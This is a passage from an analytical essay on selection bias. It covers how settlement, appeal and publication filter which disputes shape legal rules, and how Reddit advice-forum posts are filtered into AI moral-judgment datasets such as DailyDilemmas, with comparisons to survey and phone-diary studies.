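The basic model cannot produce settlement rates that low. With equal stakes, random errors and trials that cost at least as much as settlements, at least half of disputes should settle. If fewer do, both sides may be overconfident, one may refuse to bargain, or settling may cost more than going to trial. Some suits also end with neither a settlement nor a real contest, as when a defendant never responds.

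Klerman had the same difficulty with the medieval prosecutions he studied. He estimated that 47% of the cases that prosecutors did not drop went to trial, but in his simulations the trial rate never exceeded 14% when trials cost more than settlement. He suggests that trials were cheap because almost nobody hired a lawyer, while settling was expensive because judges fined people for it.

Low costs may also help explain the Taiwanese figure. Lawyers there usually charge a flat fee of $1,500 to $2,500 for each stage of a case, and an ordinary suit that reaches judgment typically takes less than six months. The model predicts that cheap trials are less concentrated among close cases. If that is right, judgments from a country with cheap courts and few settlements should resemble the suits filed there much more closely than American trial verdicts resemble American suits, though they would still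 omit everyone who never sued.

### What win rates can still reveal

Klerman and Lee know of only one study that directly tests Priest and Klein's claim that win rates reveal nothing about the law or the suits. Siegelman and Donohue (1995) reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding another, and so are more likely to bring weak discrimination suits. If the selection of cases for trial hid this change completely, plaintiffs would win as often in recessions as at other times, but they won less often. They also found that the strongest and weakest suits were more likely to settle than those in between. This supports the idea that close cases are more likely to go to trial, though the tendency was not strong enough to hide a change in the cases people bring.

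Research on judges supports the same conclusion. Outcomes vary with a judge's race, gender and appointing president. If litigants fully adjusted their settlements to the judge they faced, these differences would disappear from the win rate.

Klerman and Lee showed in 2014 that partial selection also allows some inference when one side knows more than the other. Suppose the law changes in the patients' favour, raising the less culpable surgeons' chance of losing at trial from 25% to 35% and the others' from 80% to 90%. Patients still do best by demanding a sum that only the more culpable surgeons will pay, so only the less culpable go to trial. The patients' win rate at trial rises from 25% to 35%, which a researcher could detect by comparing trials before and after the change. But the trials alone would not show that, if every dispute had been tried, patients would have won 58% before the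 change and 68% after it.

Even the direction of a change in win rates can be ambiguous. The discrimination suits that Siegelman and Donohue studied succeeded less often in recessions, but stricter judging would also have lowered the win rate. They had reason to attribute the drop to weaker suits only because they also knew the state of the economy, which a collection of judgments does not record.

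## What happens when rules are made from the cases that reach court

Judges make law mainly when they decide appeals and publish their reasons, because lower courts must follow those reasons in later cases. Lawyers call law made this way common law. A jury's verdict decides only one dispute, so a tried case has to pass two more filters, appeal and publication, before it can shape a rule. The judges who write the rule must then guess what all the other situations it covers are like.

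### From verdict to published opinion

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, imagine a tobacco company that settles two dozen suits, accepts the verdict in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the warnings were especially clear and the smoker kept smoking after his health began to fail. A lawyer who represents smokers instead appeals for a sympathetic client whose suit the judge dismissed before it reached a jury. Neither appeal resembles the usual smoker's suit. Settlement may leave courts with more cases whose outcome is in doubt, but a litigant with many similar suits can also choose the facts on which it wants judges to make a rule.

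The highest courts then choose among the appeals. The United States Supreme Court gave full opinions in 83 of the 7,781 cases presented to it in the term that began in October 2003 (Schauer, 2006, *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*). In *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, Kastellec and Lax (2008) report that over the twentieth century the federal courts of appeals reversed the lower court in about 30% of their published decisions, while the Supreme Court reversed in about 60% of its cases. They think the more likely explanation is that the justices pick cases they want to reverse, while appeals judges hear many routine ones, though the justices may simply be stricter.

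Many appeals end without a published opinion. Siegelman and Donohue compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990). Kastellec and Lax cite that comparison when they warn that published decisions alone can give an incomplete or misleading picture of a court.

Even a published opinion usually doesn't show how close the case was. Appellate judges write confidently whichever way they decide, and on many courts they avoid open dissent. Schauer and Zeckhauser recall Justice Brandeis telling Justice Cardozo that a judge only has to be 51% right. So a reader who takes opinions at face value will see firm answers to questions the judges may have found very hard.

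### How a court's choice of cases distorts its doctrine

Political scientists often try to infer a court's doctrine from its decisions. They list the facts of each case, record who won, and estimate how much each fact affected the result. They can't check these estimates against the court's real preferences, because nobody knows what those are. To get around this problem, Kastellec and Lax invented a court and set its preferences themselves.

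Their invented court ruled on whether police searches were lawful. It gave each fact a weight, and the weights determined the chance that it would uphold a search:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 1.97 − 2.77 × home + 1.73 × warrant + …

A fact counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The terms left out here cover facts such as whether the police searched a car or made an arrest at the same time. If officers search a home without a warrant and nothing else applies, s is −0.80 and the chance is 31%. With a warrant, s is 0.93 and the chance is 72%. Kastellec and Lax took the weights from an analysis of real Supreme Court decisions. They doubted that the weights were accurate, but they needed only a plausible doctrine to use as the truth.

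They then applied the weights to 12,610 cases, which were ten copies of a random sample of published search cases from the federal courts of appeals. They drew each verdict at random according to the search's chance of being upheld, so the court struck down 28% of searches with a 72% chance. The court upheld about three quarters of the searches overall. Next they had the court choose 300 cases, 120 by a deliberate strategy and 180 at random. They estimated the weights from those 300 alone and used the estimates to predict the verdicts in the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy.

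| How the court chose the 120 cases | Other cases predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
| At random | 19% |
| Close cases, with a 45–55% chance of upholding the search | 18% |
| Anomalous cases, where the facts pointed clearly one way and the verdict went the other | 30% |
| Anomalous cases in which the court struck down the search | 53% |

The 19% error rate in the first row is roughly the best anyone could do, because the verdicts involve some chance. Someone who had read nothing and guessed that every search was lawful would have been wrong 25% of the time, which is better than someone who had carefully studied the anomalous cases.

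Close cases distorted the estimates so little because the court chose them for their facts and then gave those facts their usual weight. A researcher could still see how much a warrant mattered. The anomalous cases were selected because their verdicts contradicted their facts, so the sample was full of apparently unlawful searches that the court had upheld and apparently lawful ones that it had not. Searching a home actually lowered by about 40 percentage points the chance that the court would uphold the search, but estimates from the anomalous cases typically showed an increase of 3.5 points.

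Choosing close cases still made the share of unlawful searches in the sample about 11 percentage points too high, because close cases split evenly between lawful and unlawful searches and the full set did not. A researcher could not have spotted the worst samples from their margins of error. For the effect of a warrant, the sampling strategies with the least accurate estimates had the narrowest margins.

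Kastellec and Lax think this explains an odd result in an earlier study. Klein and Hume (2003) estimated the Supreme Court's weights from its decisions and used them to judge whether appeals courts were obeying it. The appeals courts seemed to disobey in 21% of cases. But in about half the cases where liberal panels seemed to disobey, they had upheld the search, the result liberal judges usually like less. Conservative panels had ruled against the search in 37% of the cases where they seemed to disobey. Judges have little reason to defy the Supreme Court to reach a result they dislike, so it is more likely that the estimated weights were wrong because the Court had not chosen its cases at random.

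The simulations do not show which strategy the real justices follow when choosing cases, and the damage ranges from almost none to severe depending on the strategy. The high reversal rate suggests that they consider how the lower court ruled as well as the facts of the case. A sample of the petitions they refused would help identify their strategy, and Kastellec and Lax think a random sample would be enough for many purposes.

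### Taking one case as typical

Kastellec and Lax wrote about scholars who read a court's decisions. Judges have a similar problem when they write a rule, often with only one case in front of them.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1870 that the merit of the common law was that it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards." Defenders of this method argue that a real dispute shows a judge what a rule will do to people, while a legislature has to speculate. Schauer thinks the dispute may mislead more than it informs. A rule governs many future events, so whoever writes it needs a fair idea of what they will be like, but the judge knows only one case in great detail and has to imagine the rest.

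Schauer relies on three findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic), so someone buying insurance will overestimate the risk of a hurricane if one struck last week. People also stay too close to the first figure or example they meet, even after a warning to ignore it (anchoring). A judge who realises that her case is unusual may therefore adjust her picture of other cases too little. Finally, the striking features of the first case affect which other cases she thinks of, so she remembers more cases like it. Schauer calls this issue framing.

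He thinks having to decide the case makes things worse. Pilots busy with the controls can miss another aircraft in plain sight, and similarly, a judge working out who should win has less attention for people who are not in the room. She also wants to do justice to the two parties in front of her, so if a slightly odd rule gives the right result for them, she may adopt it without noticing how it affects everyone else.

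Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders that contained some trivial errors. A jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court, which had barely considered libel before, ruled that public officials could win such suits only with clear proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Forty years later no other country had adopted the rule. Schauer and Zeckhauser suggest that the Court would almost certainly have written a different rule for a more typical case, such as a newspaper accusing a local official of financial misconduct.

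They claim that the facts of the case produced the rule, not that the rule is bad. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what rule the same justices would have made in a more ordinary libel suit. Other democracies chose different rules, which is some evidence for the claim, but those countries also have different constitutions and a different press.

Schauer's other examples are similar. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court wrote a rule about which experts may testify. The expert in that case had blamed the design of a tyre that its owner had worn bald and badly repaired more than once. Schauer argues that the Court therefore wrote a rule suited to bogus experts, without any serious data on how many experts are bogus. He admits that he may have picked his examples because they came easily to mind, and he calls them an existence theorem, meaning they prove only that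 the effect can happen. A few lines later he writes that they show the effect is frequent, although such examples cannot show how often it happens.

The psychological evidence is broader but less direct. Schauer cites experiments in which irrelevant starting figures influenced judges' awards of damages. He also argues that a vivid example gives people some real information in the laboratory too, so the experiments already measure its net effect, which is distortion. This assumes that a judge learns no more from a case than the experiments' subjects learned from their examples, but a judge who knew nothing about libel might learn a lot more.

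Researchers could test this by asking some judges to write a rule while deciding a real dispute and others to write one from a general description of the problem, then checking how well each rule handled a random sample of the situations it covered. Schauer proposes a narrower hypothesis, that a real unrepresentative case distorts judgment more than an imagined one, and says in a footnote that he will not test it himself.

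### Laws named after victims

Legislators should be better placed than judges to make general rules, because they have no dispute to decide and can request statistics. Schauer and Zeckhauser think legislators often waste this advantage. They cite the growing number of American laws named after victims, including Megan's Law on registering sex offenders, Kristen's Act on missing adults and Cassie's Law on violent dating partners. Other laws came from famous crimes. The Brady Law, which restricts gun sales, is named after the press secretary wounded in the attempt to kill President Reagan, although most gun control is meant to stop professional criminals and domestic violence.

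A notorious case is sometimes typical. Lou Gehrig, the baseball player, was a medically ordinary example of the disease now named after him. Megan's case may have been typical too, and Schauer and Zeckhauser do not claim otherwise. They worry about how the examples get chosen. Nobody campaigning for a law will present an unsympathetic victim, even if most victims are less sympathetic than the one chosen, and legislators are unlikely to pass a law that fails to help the person whose story prompted it.

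Schauer and Zeckhauser compare a case to an object that casts a shadow. A policy based on the case should cover only the situations in its shadow, meaning those that resemble it in the ways that matter. Because the case is so vivid, people overestimate the size of its shadow and apply the policy to situations at the blurred edge. Schauer and Zeckhauser call this the penumbra problem.

A publicized case can affect private decisions too. Restaurant owners all heard that a jury had punished McDonald's for serving coffee that was too hot. Few heard about similar suits that judges dismissed or companies settled cheaply, and newspapers do not report the billions of hot drinks that hurt nobody. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee became cooler across America as a result, but they have no measurements. Even an owner who knew the true odds might have served cooler coffee, because the publicity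 could have encouraged customers to sue.

They concede that their argument relies on memorable examples, as a referee also pointed out. One could test it by taking a random sample of laws, noting which ones followed a notorious event, and comparing that event with official records of the problem the law addresses. If the named victims were about as typical as Lou Gehrig, the argument would be much weaker.

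### The people who obey the rule

An unusually careful judge might avoid all these mistakes and still write a poor rule, because the existing law affects which cases she sees. Schauer and Zeckhauser take this point from Gillian Hadfield's *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992). Any rule leads some people to comply and others to give up the activity it regulates. Neither group has much reason to be in court, so the judge sees people who broke the rule and people whose compliance is in doubt.

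Suppose courts hold chainsaw makers liable for injuries unless their saws have a particular guard. Some companies fit the guard cheaply. One small firm finds it too expensive and stops making saws. Another company leaves the guard off, and a customer who loses a finger sues it. The judge learns a lot about what happens without a guard, but very little about what guards cost the firms that fitted them or what customers lost when the small firm stopped making saws. Even if she wants only the rule that is best for everybody, she lacks the facts to find it. Unlike the psychological argument, this one does not assume that she makes any mistake in reasoning.

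Schauer describes a similar problem with rules that work well. Every general rule sometimes gives the wrong result, as when a speed limit slows a good driver on an empty road. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule gives the right result in 9,900 events out of 10,000. If half of the 100 wrong results go to court, and only one in a thousand of the right ones does, judges will see 50 failures and about 10 successes. A rule that is right 99% of the time will look wrong in five out of six court cases, and the judges may decide to change it.

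### Whether litigation weeds out bad rules

Some economists think the same filter makes the common law better over time, even without wise judges. Schauer writes that Paul Rubin and George Priest both argued in 1977 that people litigate more often over inefficient rules because those rules cost them more, which gives courts more chances to change them.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose there are two rules, one better than the other. Courts reconsider the worse rule in 30% of years and the better rule in 10%, and each time they choose between the two by tossing a coin. They therefore abandon the worse rule in 15% of years and the better one in 5%. Over a long period, the better rule will be in force three quarters of the time, even though the judges don't know which rule is better.

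Now suppose that Schauer is right and judges who reconsider the better rule see mainly its failures, so they replace it nine times out of ten. The better rule is still in force about 63% of the time.

Schauer raises another, more serious objection, that a clear rule discourages litigation even if it is a bad rule, because the side it disadvantages expects to lose and settles. If courts therefore reconsider the worse rule in 10% of years, the same rate as for the better rule, the better rule is in force only 36% of the time.

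Priest's own later work with Klein supports Schauer here, because in their model two sides with equal stakes go to trial only if they disagree about who would win. A costly rule therefore leads to trials only if its boundaries are unclear or someone thinks the court might abandon it. Schauer accepts that companies and other frequent litigants may fight a clear rule hoping to change it, but he expects them to do so too rarely to correct the original mistake.

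His two complaints are in tension. Courts will tinker too much with good rules only if the people those rules treat badly go to court, but bad rules will survive only if the people they treat badly stay away. Both could be true of different rules, for instance if unclear rules attract challenges and clear ones do not. Researchers could try to find out by counting how often people challenge clear rules that hurt them, compared with good rules that occasionally produce bad results. Even supporters of the evolutionary argument have grown cautious. Rubin suggested in 1982 that the efficiency of the common law might owe more to historical accident than to its method.

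More decisions may not bring much certainty either. Schauer and Zeckhauser ran a simulation after a referee asked whether a growing body of decisions would correct the distortions. If fraud suits differed only in how badly the defendant misled people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a court had excused a defendant at 0.64 and held another liable at 0.72, lawyers could predict every case below 0.64 or above 0.72. Each new decision between those scores would narrow the gap.

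If suits also differ in how far the victim relied on what the defendant told her, an earlier case settles a new one only if both measures favor the same side. A defendant will certainly lose if he misled people more than an earlier losing defendant did and his victim relied on him more. If he misled people more but his victim relied on him less, or the reverse, the earlier case does not decide the new one. The table gives the share of new cases that earlier decisions leave open.

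| Ways in which cases differ | After 10 decisions | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 48.8% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The simulation implies that precedents would settle almost nothing in real cases, which differ in dozens of ways. But it assumes that a reader of the decisions knows only that more misconduct is worse, and nothing about how the court weighs one factor against another. Kastellec and Lax let their researcher estimate those weights, and 300 randomly chosen cases were enough to recover the most important ones. Schauer and Zeckhauser reply that lawyers would fight over the weights, and that new factors would keep appearing as the world changed. How much people can learn from precedents therefore depends on whether the court's weights stay fairly stable and whether its cases are roughly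 a random sample.

### What judges learn from earlier cases

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), accepts most of Schauer's argument but thinks he overlooks two habits of traditional judges. One is looking for precedents. Before a judge changes a rule that gives a bad result in her case, she has to read the opinions that established it, and she will normally find at least one situation in which it worked well. Sherwin thinks one or a few examples may be enough to keep the case in front of her from dominating her thinking, especially on an appellate court, where the judges don't hear the witnesses in person.

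The other habit is reasoning by analogy. Two landowners once disputed who owned a cave. One owned the land above it, and the other owned the entrance. Sherwin imagines a court that awards the cave to the surface owner because earlier decisions gave surface owners the minerals under their land. She does not think the resemblance between caves and minerals justifies this. If the result is sound, it is because a rule giving everything underground to the surface owner is easy to apply and prevents disputes. But looking for analogies makes the judge read about minerals, wells and tunnels before writing a rule. It also tends to keep the rule narrow, so a mistake does less harm.

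Sherwin says she has no data. Her argument holds only if a few contrary examples are enough to overcome anchoring. The studies Schauer cites found that anchoring persisted despite explicit warnings, but a warning is different from a counterexample, so those studies don't settle the point. The experiment with judges could settle it if some of the judges also received a file of earlier decisions.

Earlier decisions have been through the same filters as the new one. A judge who reads twenty opinions about chainsaw injuries will have a better idea of how those injuries vary, but neither she nor an AI system that consults a stored collection of such opinions will learn about the firms that fitted the guard without complaint. Schauer recommends that courts decide narrowly at first and write a general rule only after several cases have arisen, which protects them against one unusual case but not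 against a bias that all the cases share. He notes that nobody would set a speed limit by studying only the drivers who contest their tickets, and he sees more promise in expert agencies and standing committees, which can collect evidence about ordinary events as well as disputed ones.

Sherwin also worries that these habits may be fading. Following a precedent sometimes means reaching a result the judge believes is wrong, so a judge who thought hard about the practice might abandon it. Its benefits therefore depend on judges following precedent out of training and custom, without much reflection, and she suspects that a century of criticism has already weakened the practice.

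## Which conflicts reach advice forums, and which posts become data

Most quarrels never reach a court because they are not worth a lawyer's fee, but posting on an advice forum is free. A guest who gets a cold reception for arriving late can describe the evening and read strangers' opinions the same night, so forums contain many conflicts that no judge would hear. AI researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of forum posts as examples of everyday moral judgment.

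Their main source is r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. It has about 2.8 million visitors a week, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Its posts are much closer to ordinary life than law reports are, but they are still recorded cases, and most conflicts are never recorded.

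### How the forum reaches a verdict

*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) describes the forum, where members may post a non-violent conflict that they have recently been part of. The title must begin with "AITA" (am I the asshole?) or, usually for people who have not acted yet, "WIBTA" (would I be the asshole?). Other members reply with one of five labels to blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone, blame no one, or ask for more information. They must also explain their choice, according to *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021).

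Readers vote each comment up or down. After 18 hours, a program takes the label from the highest-scoring comment and attaches it to the post as the community's verdict. The verdict is therefore one popular comment's label, not a count of the labels in all the comments. Botzer and his co-authors warn that early votes on Reddit influence later ones.

Weighting comments by votes seems to make little difference across many posts. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021. For each post they calculated the share of verdicts that blamed the poster, once with comments weighted by votes and once with every comment counted equally. The two versions correlated at 0.96. On an evenly split post, though, a few early votes could still decide the official verdict.

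The forum's posting rules don't allow violent conflicts, so someone who knew families only from its posts would think that family arguments never turn violent.

### Who posts

On the forum, the person accused usually starts the discussion, whereas in a lawsuit the person with the grievance starts the case. Yudkin et al. identified the poster as the one whose conduct was in question in 89% of posts. So Ben, the late dinner guest, is more likely than his host, Anna, to write about the evening.

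People have a reason to post about their own conduct on an advice forum if someone complained and they aren't sure the complaint was justified, or if they are sure it wasn't and want support. If they know they were inconsiderate, strangers can only tell them so. This suggests that posters' conduct is easier to defend than the conduct people complain about in general.

Yudkin and his co-authors sorted the posts into 29 types of dilemma. In posts about harming or offending someone on purpose, only 39% of the verdicts, weighted by votes, blamed the poster. Few people believe that most deliberate harm is acceptable, so those who hurt someone and then ask about it in public had probably been provoked, much as the surgeons who went to trial in the earlier example were the ones with good defences. A model that applied the 39% figure to deliberate harm in general would be far too lenient about spite.

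Selection also makes it harder to compare types of conflict. Verdicts went against posters more often for cheating (45%) and lying (43%) than for deliberate harm, which would fit the theory that people are especially sensitive to betrayed trust. But Yudkin and his co-authors concede that the forum probably leaves out egregious harm, so they can't say whether dishonesty would still draw more blame if the cases were equally serious.

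Their most reassuring result has a similar weakness. Posters who had failed to do something a friend or relative wanted received the least blame, 24%, and the researchers suggest that people may worry too much about saying no. That may be true of people who worry enough to post, but someone who never visits his sick mother and feels fine about it is unlikely to ask.

The reader also gets only one side. Anna cannot question Ben about his account, and she may never know that he has posted. Nguyen and his co-authors cite a study by Zhou, Smith and Lee, which found that posters who described themselves in the passive voice were more likely to be judged not at fault. The wording may have swayed readers, or people who had in fact been wronged may tend to write that way. Posters also skew young if they resemble Reddit's users in general, 44% of whom were aged 18 to 29, according to Yudkin and his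 co-authors. The forum would then contain more posts from employees than from managers, and more from grown children than from their parents.

### Why so few verdicts blame nobody

Botzer and his co-authors counted the verdicts in 1,260,818 comments on 7,500 posts, which members had written between January 2017 and August 2019.

| Verdict | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poster not at fault | 717,006 | 57% |
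| Poster at fault | 372,850 | 30% |
| No one at fault | 91,903 | 7% |
| Everyone at fault | 79,059 | 6% |

Researchers usually take the first label to mean that the other side is at fault, because commenters have a separate label for blaming nobody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), for example, translate the first label as "Other At Fault" in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. On that reading, the commenter blamed somebody in 93% of these comments.

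The figures count comments, and only those on posts with at least 50 comments. Nguyen and his co-authors counted official verdicts instead, and found that members cleared the poster in 65% of posts from 2018 and 55% from 2019. Posts with a verdict against the poster drew 108 comments on average, compared with 79 for posts that cleared the poster, so counting comments gives extra weight to posts where members faulted the poster.

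Only 7% of comments blamed nobody, perhaps because people in blameless conflicts rarely have anything to ask the forum. The forum's question may also encourage commenters to look for a culprit. Or the 7% may be too low. Ben asked only about himself, so a commenter who thinks that he and Anna both behaved decently may write only that Ben is not at fault.

The counts cannot show how much each of these contributes. Researchers could find out by asking people who don't use the forum to read the same posts and judge each person in the story separately. Yudkin and his co-authors did something similar when they asked paid readers for verdicts on 5,090 posts. The readers' verdicts correlated with the forum's at 0.59, which is substantial agreement, but the forum's own habits could still have a large effect. These readers also used the forum's labels, so the result can't show how the labels affect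 the answers.

Until someone does this, 7% is a poor estimate of how often nobody is to blame in the conflicts people post, and a worse one for disagreements in general, most of which end without anyone asking a stranger.

### What votes do to the posts people read

Readers vote on posts as well as comments, and the votes influence how many other people see a post. Botzer and his co-authors trained a language model to tell whether a comment judged the poster favourably, and it was right about 89% of the time on comments from r/AmItheAsshole. They then used it on ten other Reddit communities, including ones for relationship advice, legal advice and confessions, and labelled each post from 2018 by how its highest-scoring comment judged the poster. Posts with a favourable label had higher scores.

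Botzer and his co-authors read some of these posts and found that many of the favourably judged ones described a vulnerable poster whom someone else had deliberately wronged. The comments expressed sympathy for the poster and anger at the other person. If the same is true on r/AmItheAsshole, its most-read posts will contain more obvious villains than its typical ones. The researchers did not test this there, and some of the high-scoring posts in other communities, especially one for casual conversation, had no moral content.

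They also argue that being in the right causes a post to score well, since people write posts before anyone votes on them. This doesn't quite follow, because the label comes from the top comment, which readers choose by voting after the post has appeared. A post that is popular for another reason, such as being funny, might attract readers who are more likely to side with the poster.

If Botzer and his co-authors' result carries over, a researcher who collects the highest-scoring posts will get too many blameless posters. Collecting the most discussed posts will instead bring in too many guilty ones, because their posts attract more comments.

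### What researchers keep

Researchers then apply their own conditions for choosing posts, and some recent ones are strict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models argue about forum posts and looked for posts that people disagreed about. The table compares their conditions with those of the other collections.

| Collection | Posts kept | What a post needed |
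|---|---|---|
| Yudkin and colleagues | 369,161 | At least 5 comments |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 108,307 | At least 50 words and 10 comments |
| Botzer and colleagues | 7,500 | At least 50 comments |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 2,939 | At least 1,000 characters |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | 1,000 | At least 1,000 characters, and among the most split verdicts |
| Chen and colleagues | 135 | At least 50 verdicts, with extra disputed posts |

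Even the loosest conditions remove many posts. Yudkin and his co-authors started with 509,230 posts and Nguyen and his co-authors with 148,691, and both teams dropped about 27%. Both say that posts with few comments are generally of low quality. Many probably are, but a post may also get only three replies because the answer is obvious. In that case, a minimum number of comments would remove easy cases along with low-quality posts. Comparing the verdicts on the dropped posts with those on the rest would show whether this happens.

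A minimum length has a similar effect. A thousand characters is roughly 180 words, and Ben could explain in about thirty that his train stopped in a tunnel, that he sent a message and that Anna is still annoyed. Simple conflicts are quick to describe, so they are more likely to fall below the minimum. The average lengths Nguyen and his co-authors report are consistent with this. Posts in which everyone was at fault were the longest, at 433 words, while those in which only the poster was at fault averaged 371.

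Some posts disappear before researchers can apply any conditions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found 3,272 available posts from the first three months of 2025, or about 36 a day. Yudkin and his co-authors kept about 300 a day from 2018 to 2021, even after filtering. The forum may have become quieter, moderators or posters may have deleted posts, or the archive may be incomplete. If moderators removed most of the missing posts, their decisions filter the data more than anything in the table, and the researchers' conditions don't reflect those decisions.

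### Choosing disputed posts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the 1,000 posts with the most disagreement because they thought these would be a better test of the models' values. That is about 31% of the posts they found. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the verdicts:

disagreement = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

Each p is the share of comments that chose one of the five labels, and labels that nobody chose are left out. The result is zero if everyone agrees and 0.69 if half the comments blame the poster and half clear him.

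Entropy rises when opinions scatter as well as when they divide evenly. If 70% of comments clear the poster and the other three verdicts get 10% each, the entropy is 0.94, so the post counts as more disputed than one split evenly between two verdicts. Some of the 1,000 posts may therefore have a clear majority verdict rather than a close split.

In an experiment on how people change their minds when they learn what others think, Chen and colleagues measured controversy differently. They merged the labels into two groups, according to whether the commenter blamed the poster, and used the smaller group's share of comments as the score. The evenly split post scores 0.5, the maximum, while the scattered one scores 0.2. A post could therefore be among the most disputed in one collection and fairly settled in the other.

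Chen and colleagues included extra disputed posts so that their 135 dilemmas would cover the range from consensus to an even split. That suits an experiment about disagreement, but anyone who later treats the 135 as typical of the forum will overestimate how much its members disagree, as will anyone who treats the 1,000 posts that way.

### Turning posts into new scenarios

Some collections keep only part of the original conflict. Scruples (Lourie et al., 2021) draws directly on r/AmItheAsshole. Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes et al., 2020) takes one-line situations from several Reddit communities and breaks people's judgments of them into rules of thumb. For each judgment, it records details such as whether the behaviour is legal, how much social pressure surrounds it and what share of people would probably agree.

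Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used Social Chemistry to build *DailyDilemmas*, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas for testing which values AI models favour. They started from short descriptions of actions and left out those that nearly everyone judges the same way. For some of the remaining actions, about 50% of people were likely to agree with the judgment, and for others 75% to 90%.

They then asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to turn each action into an ethical dilemma, using one sentence each to set the scene, explain the conflict, and ask which of two things to do. One starting action was "staying at a stable job", which many people do every day without thinking about it. GPT-4 added a moral conflict in which you work for a drug company, discover that it is hiding harmful side effects, and must decide whether to risk your job by exposing it.

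GPT-4 then wrote a short story about the bad consequences of each choice. The stories helped Chiu and her co-authors work out who each choice might affect and which values were at stake, but they added another problem, because none describes a choice that turned out fine. For a guest deciding whether to eat a dish he dislikes, one story ends in food poisoning and the other in a strained friendship. In real life, he would usually eat a little and the evening would go on.

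They had sensible reasons for working this way. AI models had become good at earlier tests with clear answers, and invented dilemmas avoid using the private troubles of Reddit users who never agreed to take part. To check whether the dilemmas were realistic, they took 30 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, found the three most similar dilemmas in their collection for each, and judged that half of the pairs really matched. Because the check looked only at the closest matches for each post, it shows that some of the dilemmas resemble forum posts, not that a typical one does. It also uses the forum as a stand-in for real life, which the forum only partly resembles.

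*Are Rules Meant to be Broken* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) began with about 400,000 posts from five Reddit communities. An AI model rewrote each post as a moral dilemma with two mutually exclusive actions. Kumar and Jurgens then sorted 10,000 of these dilemmas into 200 groups by topic and kept the most central one from each group. The resulting set covers a wide range of topics, but a rare topic counts as much as a common one. The rewriting also removes options. Ben could have sent a message, left home earlier or brought a bottle of wine as an apology, and a version with two actions has to drop at least one of these.

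### How ordinary the posts are

Despite these filters, forum posts are far more ordinary than the dilemmas philosophers invent, in which people push strangers in front of trolleys or decide who gets a kidney. Nguyen and his co-authors point out that few people will ever face such a choice, but nearly everyone will deal with awkward in-laws at a wedding. They sorted 94% of the posts they studied into 47 topics and found that most posts combined at least two topics, such as family and money. Yudkin and his co-authors found that the largest groups of posts were about family (21%), the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%). Their clearest examples of unfairness were about skipping a queue, splitting the rent and paying back one's mother.

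To check whether the mix of dilemmas was specific to Reddit, they also asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry about whether they were in the wrong. Other participants sorted the answers into the same 29 types. Types that were common on the forum were generally common in the survey too, with a correlation of 0.73. The two sources also matched fairly well on how wrong people judged each type to be, with a correlation of 0.68.

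Despite the correlation of 0.73, some types differed greatly in frequency between the forum and the survey. The most common type on the forum was doing something that a friend, partner or relative disapproved of, while in the survey it was unintended harm. Invasions of privacy appeared in 2.3% of forum posts but in more than 10% of survey answers. This gap may be partly because a computer model labelled most of the forum posts, while people, who may assign types more freely, labelled the survey answers.

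The survey also shares the forum's main filter, since both collect events that made someone wonder whether they had done wrong. The match therefore supports the claim that the forum's mix of worries resembles other people's. It can't show how often people worry, how often their worries are justified, or how many interactions worry nobody.

Weddings, for example, are probably more common on the forum than in most people's lives. A guest may attend only one or two a year, but weddings involve money, family and high expectations. None of these studies measured how much of ordinary life weddings take up, so their over-representation is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

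### What a phone diary found

To learn what the worries leave out, researchers have to ask people about times when nothing went wrong. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues sent signals to the phones of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They could also answer "none of the above".

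In 71% of the 13,240 diary reports, participants described no morally notable event. Moral acts made up 15.3% of all reports and immoral acts 13.6%, so just over half of the morally notable events were good ones, such as one person helping another. About half of these events concerned care or harm, and good deeds made up a large share of that half. A good deed reaches r/AmItheAsshole only if it led to a conflict.

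If immoral events were as frequent all day as they were in the diary reports, the participants together would have had about 2,000 hours a day that contained one, counting events they only heard about. The whole forum produced about 300 usable posts a day, so a group small enough to fit in a large theatre would have encountered several times as many immoral events as the forum supplied cases.

One study measured a selection effect directly. Participants were more likely to report doing or receiving a moral act than an immoral one, but more than twice as likely to hear about an immoral act as a moral one, through gossip or other channels. People may flatter themselves when they report their own conduct, but that would not explain why they also reported receiving more good deeds than bad ones. News of bad behaviour seems to spread further. Hearsay also covers a wider range of events than personal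 experience, including distant crimes in the news, so the gap doesn't come only from what people choose to repeat.
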